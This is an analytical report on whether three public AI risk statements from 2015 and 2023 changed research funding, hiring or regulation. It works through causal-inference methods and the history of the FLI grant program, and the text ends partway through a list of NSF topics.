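# Did high-profile AI risk statements change funding, hiring or regulation?

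## The three statements and what they asked for

Between 2015 and 2023, thousands of researchers, executives and public figures signed three statements about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An open letter in January 2015 (the 2015 letter) called for research on making AI reliable and useful. Another in March 2023 (the pause letter) called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A one-sentence statement in May 2023 (the extinction statement) addressed the risk of human extinction from AI. People have since credited or blamed the three statements for new research funding, new government bodies, distraction from harms that AI was already causing, and benefits to large AI companies. The requests had little in common, so checking these claims starts with what each statement asked for and of whom.

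The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised both letters, was founded in 2014 and works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark among its founders. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* describes Elon Musk's foundation as a major donor. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco non-profit behind the extinction statement, does research, field-building and advocacy on what it calls societal-scale risks from AI. Its director is Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher.

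AI safety is work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, though counts of its funding and staff mostly include only work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Present harms are the ones AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and lost work. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) also lists misinformation, concentrated economic power, weapons and environmental damage. Present harms and existential risks are not always clearly separate. The pause letter put propaganda and job losses in the same paragraph as the loss of control over civilisation.

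### The 2015 letter

FLI drafted the 2015 letter around its first conference, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reported that about 70 researchers attended and that FLI kept journalists out so that people could speak candidly. The conference aimed to find research directions that would maximise the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls", according to Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), and the letter uses nearly the same phrase.

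FLI announced the letter on Sunday 11 January 2015 in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). Many accounts date its release to Monday 12 January, when CNET covered it in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). FLI's current web page for the letter is dated 28 October 2015, which the January coverage rules out. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, put the initial list at just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The list had grown to nearly 7,000 names when *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter that winter, and FLI's page now shows 11,251.

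The early signatories included people who disagreed sharply about where AI was heading. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the three founders of DeepMind. So did Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity. Most of the headlines were about Stephen Hawking and Musk, who also signed.

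Such a group could agree because the text asked for so little. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends "expanded research" to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, and explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions no sum of money, no deadline, and no company or government agency. The detail is in a twelve-page attachment, which Longterm Wiki's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* attributes to Tegmark, Daniel Dewey and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. It proposes work on the economic effects of AI, on law and ethics (who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, for instance) and on computer science. The computer science comes under four heads:

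- verification: did the engineers build the system right?
- validity: did they build the right system?
- security: can outsiders manipulate it?
- control: if the system turns out wrong, can people still fix it?

Most of the attachment concerns nearer-term problems, though it closes with the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence. In *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, published in The Conversation, an early signatory gave the example of AI that raises prosperity even for the people it puts out of work.

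People disagree about how far the letter was a warning. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to it, told Popular Science that it was meant to calm fears of an AI takeover and raise near-term concerns. Viktoriya Krakovna, an FLI co-founder, was alarmed that reporters wrote almost exclusively about superintelligence. The magazine's writer agreed with them at first, then added an update conceding that the article had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence. The text supports both readings, since it is mild in tone and broad enough to cover research on either near-term concerns or superintelligence.

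FLI also helped organise a letter against autonomous weapons in July 2015, which Tegmark (2015) announced in *Open letter on AI weapons*. Some accounts treat the two letters as one.

### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several organisations working on AI. The other signatories did not help draft it, and FLI says they learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign.

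The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but became public on 29 March. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, linked to it on a discussion forum in the first hours of that day. Fortune (2023) covered it the same day, when it had more than 1,100 signatures, and Mathews (2023), in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, wrote on 30 March that it had come out "yesterday". *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, also dates the signing to 29 March. The earlier date probably comes from the period when FLI was collecting signatures under a press embargo. For comparing news coverage or public opinion before and after the letter, 29 March is therefore the better starting date. It falls about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model that prompted the letter.

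The embargo did not hold, and pranksters signed the letter under false names. The names of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list until FLI removed them. In Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, an FLI officer confirmed that both signatures were fake. Other impostors signed as LeCun and as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, and FLI stopped displaying new names until it had checked them. The letter had 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023 and 33,705 in a February 2026 copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

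The genuine signatories included Bengio, Russell, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. A few researchers at DeepMind and Microsoft also signed, but nobody at OpenAI did.

Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) makes its requests in stages. First, all laboratories should "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable and should include all the key companies, which would spend the time writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, under outside audit. Should the companies fail to agree on this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. In parallel, developers should work with policymakers on a list of measures:

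- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and other ways to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The letter's central request was unclear because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and the letter gave no measure. FLI's follow-up page suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used to train a model, with the pause applying above some threshold, but named no figure. FLI also said there that it was addressing a very small number of companies and did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale.

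### The extinction statement

The idea for the extinction statement came from David Krueger, then a machine learning professor at the University of Cambridge, who later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the signing. Hendrycks first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had just left Google, and from there it reached the major AI laboratories (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), CAIS published the statement on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 signatures, each of which it had confirmed by email or personal contact.

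The text is 22 words. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and groups that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It assigns no one a task. Hendrycks told Roose that the text was deliberately short because a long list of proposed interventions "dilutes the message" and would have divided people who share the concern but disagree about what to do.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in the short preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted the statement to "open up discussion" and let experts see how many others took those risks seriously. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the same hope using the term "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming outlandish. Krueger told the Canadian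 members that extinction had been a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared they would lose their careers for raising it. He is not a neutral witness, but his account is consistent with Hendrycks, who told reporters that colleagues had shared such worries only in private.

This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology and science officers also signed. Meta's leaders did not, including LeCun, who had signed in 2015.

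Bengio and Russell signed all three statements. Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed in January 2015 and May 2023 but not in March 2023. The March letter was the only one that would have required their employers to give anything up, though that may not be why they didn't sign it. Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", a quote repeated in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), and the missing definition gives his complaint some weight. Still, signing the extinction statement in May committed a company to no particular policy. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press noted that Altman called for an international regulator that same month, but this proposal wasn't part of the statement he signed.

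### What would count as success

The 2015 letter called for more research on the topics in its attachment, and grants and publications can show whether that research grew. Because the letter gave no amount or date, even slight growth would meet its request.

The pause letter's main request is much easier to judge, because it had a start date, a minimum length and a short list of companies that could comply. No leading laboratory announced such a pause. The policy list can be judged in more detail, since each item can be compared with the laws and institutions that came later.

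The extinction statement made no specific request that a company or government could comply with or refuse. It can only be judged by the aim in its preamble, which was to make severe risks easier to discuss. The evidence for that has to come from what researchers, journalists and officials were willing to say before and after. This is a less strict test, and the statement might appear to pass it by luck, because ChatGPT had been public for six months by then and people were talking about AI anyway.

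Even the pause letter's literal request may be a poor measure of what its signatories wanted. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories at MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest through written forms.

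Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the letter to have public impact. A large majority worried about disinformation, fraud, job losses or the power of a few companies, and did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and hoped to make the public and regulators take notice. Some also wanted to give developers an excuse to slow down. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, believed the letter had provided "some cover to companies for being cautious", but admitted that nobody could know how fast they would have gone without it.

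Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, and they acknowledge its small sample and its bias towards people willing to talk. At least one of the paper's figures is unreliable, since it gives the letter over 50,000 signatures, nearly twice FLI's own count for early May. The interviewees approved how the students presented their views, so misquotation is not much of a concern. Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the interviews took place weeks after the letter was published, when it was already clear that the laboratories were carrying on, and few people like to say they expected something that didn't happen. The three dozen academics and executives interviewed also cannot speak for some 30,000 signatories.

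The study is still good evidence that a number of the experts whose names gave the letter its authority wanted attention and regulation more than the pause itself. FLI had a similar fallback aim. Two days after the release, it wrote on a follow-up page that the proposed pause could "help channel the political will" for measures that would take longer than six months. Judging the letter by that aim is fair to the people who signed it, but makes failure much harder to establish, since almost any later hearing or bill on AI could count as a result.

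## How to tell an effect from a coincidence

Hearings, grants and new laws followed the statements of 2015 and 2023, but some of them would have come anyway. To credit a statement with an effect, analysts have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the statement, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so analysts have to estimate it from earlier trends, the order of events and what decision-makers revealed about their reasons.

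Researchers have rarely separated the effects of open letters from coincidence. *Conflating scholarly and science communication practices* examines nine letters that academics wrote about climate change in 2018 and 2019, and treats such letters as an understudied form of science communication. It draws on 13 interviews with people who started or co-wrote the letters, and focuses more on how they produced the letters than on what the letters achieved. The methods below come mostly from political science and public health.

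### Other events at the same time

A confounder is another event that could have produced the same change. The 2015 letter had at least two. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014 and brought the argument about uncontrollable machines to many readers. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had also advanced quickly since 2012, when a network from Hinton's group in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A donor who became interested in AI risk in 2015 may have read the book or noticed this progress, and might have become interested without the letter.

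The calendar for 2023 is much more crowded.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March 2023 | The pause letter becomes public |
| 29 March 2023 | TIME publishes an article by Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown of AI development |
| Early May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google and warns about the dangers of AI |
| 30 May 2023 | CAIS publishes the extinction statement |

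Five of these six events fell within eleven weeks, and some led to others. GPT-4 prompted the pause letter, and Yudkowsky wrote his article in response to the letter, which he thought asked for too little. If the article changed an official's mind, the letter and GPT-4 were also partly responsible.

### Four grades of evidence

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events from documents, testimony and the order in which things happened. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) gives the example of Nina Tannenwald's research on why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after 1945. She looked in official documents, memoirs and biographies for signs that public horror at the bombings had restrained later presidents. The question about AI statements also concerns whether a public reaction reached the people making decisions.

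Collier sorts evidence by whether an explanation needs it and whether it is enough to establish the explanation:

- A straw in the wind is neither necessary nor sufficient. It makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible.
- A hoop test is necessary but not sufficient. An explanation that fails it is out, and one that passes is still only a candidate.
- A smoking gun is sufficient but not necessary. Finding one confirms the explanation, while finding none only weakens it.
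- Doubly decisive evidence is both, and so confirms one explanation and rules out the others. BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely have any.

For the three AI statements, the available evidence falls into four grades, strongest first:

1. A documented link: a decision-maker names the statement as a reason or source for a decision.
2. A matching decision: its timing and content fit a request that was distinctive to the statement.
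3. A trend break: a measured series departs from the path it was on before the event.
4. Mere sequence: something happened afterwards.

A documented link between a statement and a decision is strong evidence of an effect, but it can mislead. An official who has already made a decision may cite a famous letter to make the decision look better, so a private memo written before the decision is better evidence than a speech given after it. The official also has to connect the statement to a decision. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the extinction statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". His post shows that he had seen the statement, but not whether he acted on it.

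The second grade depends on the word "distinctive". If a laboratory had stopped training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months from April 2023, the pause letter would have been the obvious explanation. The letter also lists liability for harm among its policies, but a law making developers liable is a much weaker match because other people wanted it too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* pointed out that the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned mainly with present harms, had called for liability in a separate open letter. The extinction statement made no specific request, so there can hardly be evidence of this grade for its influence.

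A trend break is evidence that something changed, though not of what changed it. Mere sequence is a straw in the wind.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier noted that other researchers had since replaced these yes-or-no tests with Bayesian ones, which weigh evidence by how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts at even odds on whether the pause letter influenced a certain minister. A parliamentary debate on AI risk that summer might have been 90% likely if the letter influenced the minister and 80% likely if it didn't, so the debate raises the analyst's estimate only from 50% to 53%. A memo in which the minister gives the letter as a reason might have been 20% likely if the letter mattered and 2% likely otherwise. Finding such a memo would raise the estimate from 50% to 91%, while searching and not finding one would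 lower it only to 45%.

Collier also points out in the addendum that rival explanations can be true at the same time. GPT-4 may have persuaded officials that AI mattered, and the letter may then have given them ideas about what to do.

### The order test

A statement cannot have caused anything that a government, company or donor announced or budgeted before the statement came out. This is a hoop test, and it is easy to apply because it requires only dates.

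In the same newsletter, a week after the extinction statement, CAIS cited a new US government research plan as a sign that policymakers were paying attention. It wrote that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI not long before. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) listed "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among the long-term risks needing more research. A notice of the plan (2023) from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, dates it to 23 May, a week before the statement. CAIS did not claim that its statement had led to the plan, but a reader could easily have thought so.

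The pause letter passes the test for the same plan because it had been public for nearly eight weeks when the plan came out, but that doesn't make it a likely cause. Officials from more than a dozen agencies produced the plan by revising earlier versions from 2016 and 2019, partly in response to public comments, and it discusses existential risk in one paragraph. Somebody could have added that paragraph late, but there is no record that anybody did so because of the letter.

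A British case is less clear-cut. On 24 April 2023, less than four weeks after the pause letter, the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. But the government had already announced the taskforce itself in March, according to its press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. *Spring Budget 2023* (2023), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, dates that announcement to the Monday of Budget week. That was 13 March, before the pause letter and the day before GPT-4 was released. The AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, had called for rapid action on foundation models in December 2022.

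The letter therefore did not create the taskforce. The order test cannot rule out an effect on the amount of funding, which the government announced only afterwards. But the stated purpose was to build national capability and spread the use of AI, whereas the letter had called for a halt. Any influence is more likely to have been on the taskforce's later turn towards safety.

The test can go wrong because people can learn of a statement before it is published. Both 2023 statements circulated privately among possible signatories before publication. For anyone who might have seen a draft, the test should use the date the draft began to circulate.

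### Measuring a trend break

When there are regular measurements from before and after an event, the usual tool is an interrupted time series. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, use a model of this form:

y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

- y is the quantity measured at time t, such as the number of articles about AI risk in a given week.
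- a is the level of the series at the start, when t is zero.
- b is the amount by which it rose in each period before the event.
- T is the time of the event. D is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards.
- c is the immediate jump or drop at T.
- d is the change in slope after T, so that the series then rises by b + d in each period.
- The error is whatever variation the rest of the model leaves unexplained.

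The counterfactual is the old line, a + b·t, continued past the event. The estimated effect at any later time t is c + d·(t − T), the gap between the old line and the new one.

Many researchers write the last term as d·t·D, without subtracting T. The model is the same, but c has a different meaning, and *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2024) found that published studies sometimes misinterpret c. If a series jumps by 5 at time 10 and then rises by 2 more per period than before, c is 5 with the subtraction and −15 without it. The −15 is the gap between the two lines at time zero, but a careless reader would report it as a fall.

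Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of data, they estimated that hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%. The method suited this case unusually well because the ban had a clear starting date and the risk to the heart falls soon after exposure to smoke ends. It would have worked badly for lung cancer, which responds to smoking after long and variable delays. News coverage of AI can react within a day, so the method suits it better than it suits grants and laws, which tend to respond after longer and more variable delays.

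Lopez Bernal and colleagues acknowledge that other events at the time of the intervention are a weakness of the method, and this weakness is severe for the pause letter. Suppose an analyst with annual data tries to estimate separate jumps for GPT-4 and the letter, and gives each its own D. Both Ds are 0 up to 2022 and 1 from 2023, so the two columns of data are identical and the analyst can estimate only the sum of the two jumps. A total jump of 10 could mean 10 from GPT-4 and nothing from the letter, or the reverse, or 25 from one and −15 from the other. More years of data would not help, and monthly data have the same problem because both events happened in March. Weekly data provide only two observations between them. Daily data can separate the letter from GPT-4 but not from Yudkowsky's article, and nobody measures grants or staff daily.

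Annual series are also very short. A series from 2015 to 2025 has eleven points, only three of them after 2022. The median series in the published studies that Turner and colleagues drew on had 48 points. When they tested several estimation methods on simulated series of 6 to 100 points, the confidence intervals were generally too narrow, because neighbouring observations tend to resemble each other and so carry less information than the formulas assume.

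In an invented example, spending on a research field has been growing by 20% a year and stands at 100 in 2022. At that rate it would reach 144 in 2024, but it reaches 160, an excess of 16. These figures are not enough to tell which event of spring 2023 produced the excess, or whether ChatGPT had produced it the winter before. The size of the excess also depends on the assumed trend. Assuming instead that spending would keep rising by about 17 a year, its increase in 2022, gives a forecast of 133 for 2024 and an excess of 27.

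A control series can help with confounders by adding a second measure that other events should have affected but the statement should not have. For the pause letter, one candidate is news coverage of AI products. GPT-4 should have increased coverage of both products and risks, while the letter should mainly have increased coverage of risks. This separates the two effects only imperfectly, because a powerful new product also makes people write about danger.

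Researchers can test effects on opinion more directly. In a study described in Scimex's *Scientists protesting for the climate don't change much, study suggests*, more than 2,800 American adults read a newspaper-style article about a protest against offshore drilling. Their support for drilling did not depend on whether they thought scientists had joined or endorsed the protest. This design avoids confusion with the effects of other events happening around the same time, but reading one article about a protest is a poor substitute for seeing weeks of headlines about AI.

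### Organisers' reports on their own impact

Much of the case for the pause letter's influence comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI wrote in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", and listed what had happened "since then": a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, congressional hearings, White House meetings and opinion polls showing public worry. A year after the letter, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, admitted in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that companies had not paused and if anything had sped up. He then listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit in Britain and the EU AI Act.

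The timing of these events doesn't show that the letter caused them, because they also followed the release of GPT-4. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the letter could at most have changed the Act's contents.

The lists also suffer from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the successes. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) presented its anniversary list as "highlights", which leaves out the bills that failed and the requests nobody took up. FLI's six-month report did include one dissent, from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter. He complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Selection also affects which open letters have such lists, because organisers seldom write anniversary reports for letters that everybody has forgotten.

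Observers with no stake in the answer can make the same inference. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the letter had failed to bring about a pause but had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". That is plausible, and close to what many signatories wanted, but the article's evidence is again what people said and did afterwards.

Steve Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describe this problem as normal in advocacy, where many groups claim to have been the decisive force behind any new law. They compare two large American campaigns that had similar resources and strategies. One was for health care reform, which became law in 2010, and the other was for limits on carbon emissions, which never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mostly luck.

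"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" concludes that evaluating advocacy takes trained judgement more than scientific method, and that funders should judge organisations over long periods instead of single projects. This is a fair objection to the four grades, which favour quick and visible effects. If the extinction statement made a few civil servants less embarrassed to raise the subject, that may not show up in a memo or a change in trend. But an advocate can claim slow, invisible influence for any letter. When the only evidence is that a change followed a statement, it is sensible to call the effect unproven without ruling it out.

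Researchers can partly correct for survivorship bias when assessing the pause letter, because FLI published its policy list in March 2023, before anyone knew which measures governments would adopt. Checking every item on the list, including those where nothing happened, keeps them from selecting only the successes afterwards. They still need evidence that the letter contributed to each success.

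## Grants after the 2015 letter

On 15 January 2015, four days after FLI announced the letter, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for the research the letter had called for. The field was tiny at the time. Its two main organisations were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Yudkowsky worked, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. Each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

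### Why Musk gave the money

Musk gave his reason in the announcement of the pledge, which *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quoted the same day: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He added that he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. This comes close to a documented link, since the donor himself gave the researchers' agreement as his reason. But he did not mention the letter, and he had heard many of the same researchers in person eleven days earlier. The Future of Life Institute's conference programme shows that he spoke in Puerto Rico on 4 January, in the same session as Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn, on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction.

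FLI has explained the pledge in two ways. Kumar (2015) wrote in its July 2015 press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, that the wide agreement among the letter's signatories had "moved" Musk to fund the programme. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) instead lists the pledge, the letter and the letter's attachment on research priorities as three big results of the conference. On that account, the pledge and the letter both came out of the same meeting, and the letter did not cause the pledge.

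Musk also had earlier ties to the people involved. When CSER (2015) announced the pledge, it called him one of its advisers. Tallinn had co-founded both CSER and FLI, and he paid for the conference. Musk's later funding of OpenAI, a laboratory that no open letter had called for, also suggests that his interest didn't depend on the letter. According to PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026), he put about $38 million into OpenAI from December 2015, nearly four times the pledge.

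FLI also moved quickly, opening applications on 22 January (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*), only a week after the pledge. By then it needed criteria for judging proposals, a two-stage timetable and a fund to pay the grants. It could take the topics from the letter's attachment, but someone had probably started planning before the public saw the letter. The conference and the earlier contacts therefore explain the gift better than the letter's publication does. Publication may still have affected the gift's timing or size, and it gave Musk a respectable reason to cite.

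### From 300 applications to 37 grants

The letter's influence on how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent the money is much easier to show. The call for proposals, reproduced in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, opens by citing the letter and states that the aim is "to support such research". It then repeats the attachment's four headings for computer science, along with its questions about law, ethics and the economy. FLI offered about $6 million for projects of up to three years that aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, and would not fund work that only made it more capable. The link is clearly documented but unsurprising, because FLI published both the letter and the call.

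About 300 applicants requested a total of about $100 million, according to *AI grant results* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. A panel chose among these in late June, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. The number of applications suggests that many researchers wanted to do this kind of work, but it may also show that researchers apply for funding on any subject a funder chooses.

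The awards in the annual report break down as follows:

- 32 research projects, $4.76 million in total
- one research centre, run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge under Bostrom, $1.5 million
- four conferences and educational programmes, $0.45 million

Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, for work on aligning machines with human values. Other teams planned to study how AI systems could explain their decisions and detect situations they could not handle, and how to keep weapons under human control. Vardi, who later signed the pause letter, received $69,000 for a summit on AI and the future of work. AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310. Together with $8,700 from FHI, this was enough to pay one part-time researcher until September 2016.

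At least 13 of the 37 lead researchers had attended the Puerto Rico conference, according to FLI's caption to the group photograph. Those 13, whom FLI already knew before it published the letter, received $3.3 million, about half of the total. FLI had invited prominent people who were likely to write good proposals, so this is not in itself a sign of favouritism. But the other 24 winners are better evidence that the letter and the call reached new researchers.

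FLI has published different totals for the grants. It gave "about $7 million" in its July press release and $7.1 million in its annual report, but the programme's current page lists $6.5 million for the same 37 grants. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6.70 million. FLI does not explain the differences. The $7.1 million may be the money available, since $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from a second donor add up to just under $7.2 million. The $6.5 million may be what FLI finally paid out, if some teams used less than the panel had recommended.

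Such a shortfall is plausible because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had to spend Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so a one-year project could not draw on the money for the other two. The sum of the individual awards, $6.7 million, is the safest figure to use. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, another version of the July release, has a bigger number in its title because it counts Musk's whole pledge, including $4 million that FLI was keeping for later rounds.

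### Open Philanthropy's grant and its review

The second donor was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which later became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its staff recorded their reasons at the time, so the letter's influence is easier to trace than in Musk's case. They had been investigating why so few mainstream computer scientists seemed worried by arguments like Bostrom's. When they heard about the Puerto Rico conference, they paused the inquiry and sent two people. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" and cited the letter as evidence of what people with relevant expertise thought about AI.

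In its August 2015 report, GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, admitted that it did not know what the signatories had meant. If they wanted research on the danger of losing control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they had signed without meaning that, then people well placed to examine the question weren't examining it, which was also worrying. Either interpretation gave GiveWell reason for concern. A public protest from the signatories would have counted against the argument, but GiveWell was evidently easy to persuade.

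Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had once guessed that experts had good reasons to be unconcerned. In 2016 he wrote that several things had changed his mind, including reports from the conference, the reception of Bostrom's book and his growing acquaintance with AI researchers. That May he made AI risk a major priority for the organisation. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the many strong academics who applied to FLI's programme among the signs of interest in the field. The letter and the grants were therefore part of the reason, though only part, for a decision that mattered more in the long run than the grants did.

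Open Philanthropy joined the 2015 programme because only $6 million of Musk's money was available for the first round. After reading the initial applications, its staff expected good proposals to go unfunded. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and after the panel met in June they settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest. In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy thought it "fairly likely" that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere.

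Open Philanthropy reviewed its grant when the projects had been running for a year and a half. The review is unusually candid for a funder writing about its own grant, although staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) read it before publication. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Six of these seemed to be going fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. FLI might have funded even these eight without the extra money by reducing all the other grants.

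Open Philanthropy also influenced the selection. Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, was then one of its advisers and sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced and four won grants. The staff thought those four would probably have been rejected without his support.

The staff then sorted most of the 37 projects by how useful they looked and whether they had needed the programme.

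| Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising, and unlikely to have happened without the programme |
| 6 on policy and strategy | Somewhat likely that at least some would have happened anyway |
| 8 by people or groups in effective altruism | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| 2 on training in reasoning | Likely to be valuable |

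Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had worried about AI for years, so it is not surprising that they would have carried on. The nine projects in the second row are the clearest gain because they passed both tests. The staff had little confidence in these judgements because they had not looked at any of the projects in depth.

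The review uses FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops as a rough measure of how many researchers had encountered ideas about AI safety. The workshop count includes workshops that grantees only took part in. FLI's page on the programme also lists, among the grantees' activities, talks they gave in April and June 2015, which fail the order test because FLI had not yet announced any awards.

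Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address" AI safety while the researchers continue the work they would have done anyway. This would not show up in a count of papers, because a relabelled project produces as many papers as a new one.

The grants were also small. Many ran for three years at an average of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to be funded. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure to keep budgets low had helped drive away some strong teams from leading institutions, and that it might be one reason why the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the method later used to build GPT-4 and its successors.

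### A call from the National Science Foundation

This review also contains the best documented link between the letter and a government body, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research in the US. As Open Philanthropy understood it, NSF programme director Hector Munoz-Avila contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the 2015 letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in a public NSF call for proposals.

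That document is the National Science Foundation's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015), dated 28 August. It invites proposals on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves, and lists five topics:

- measures of how uncertain a system's performance is
- self-diagnosis
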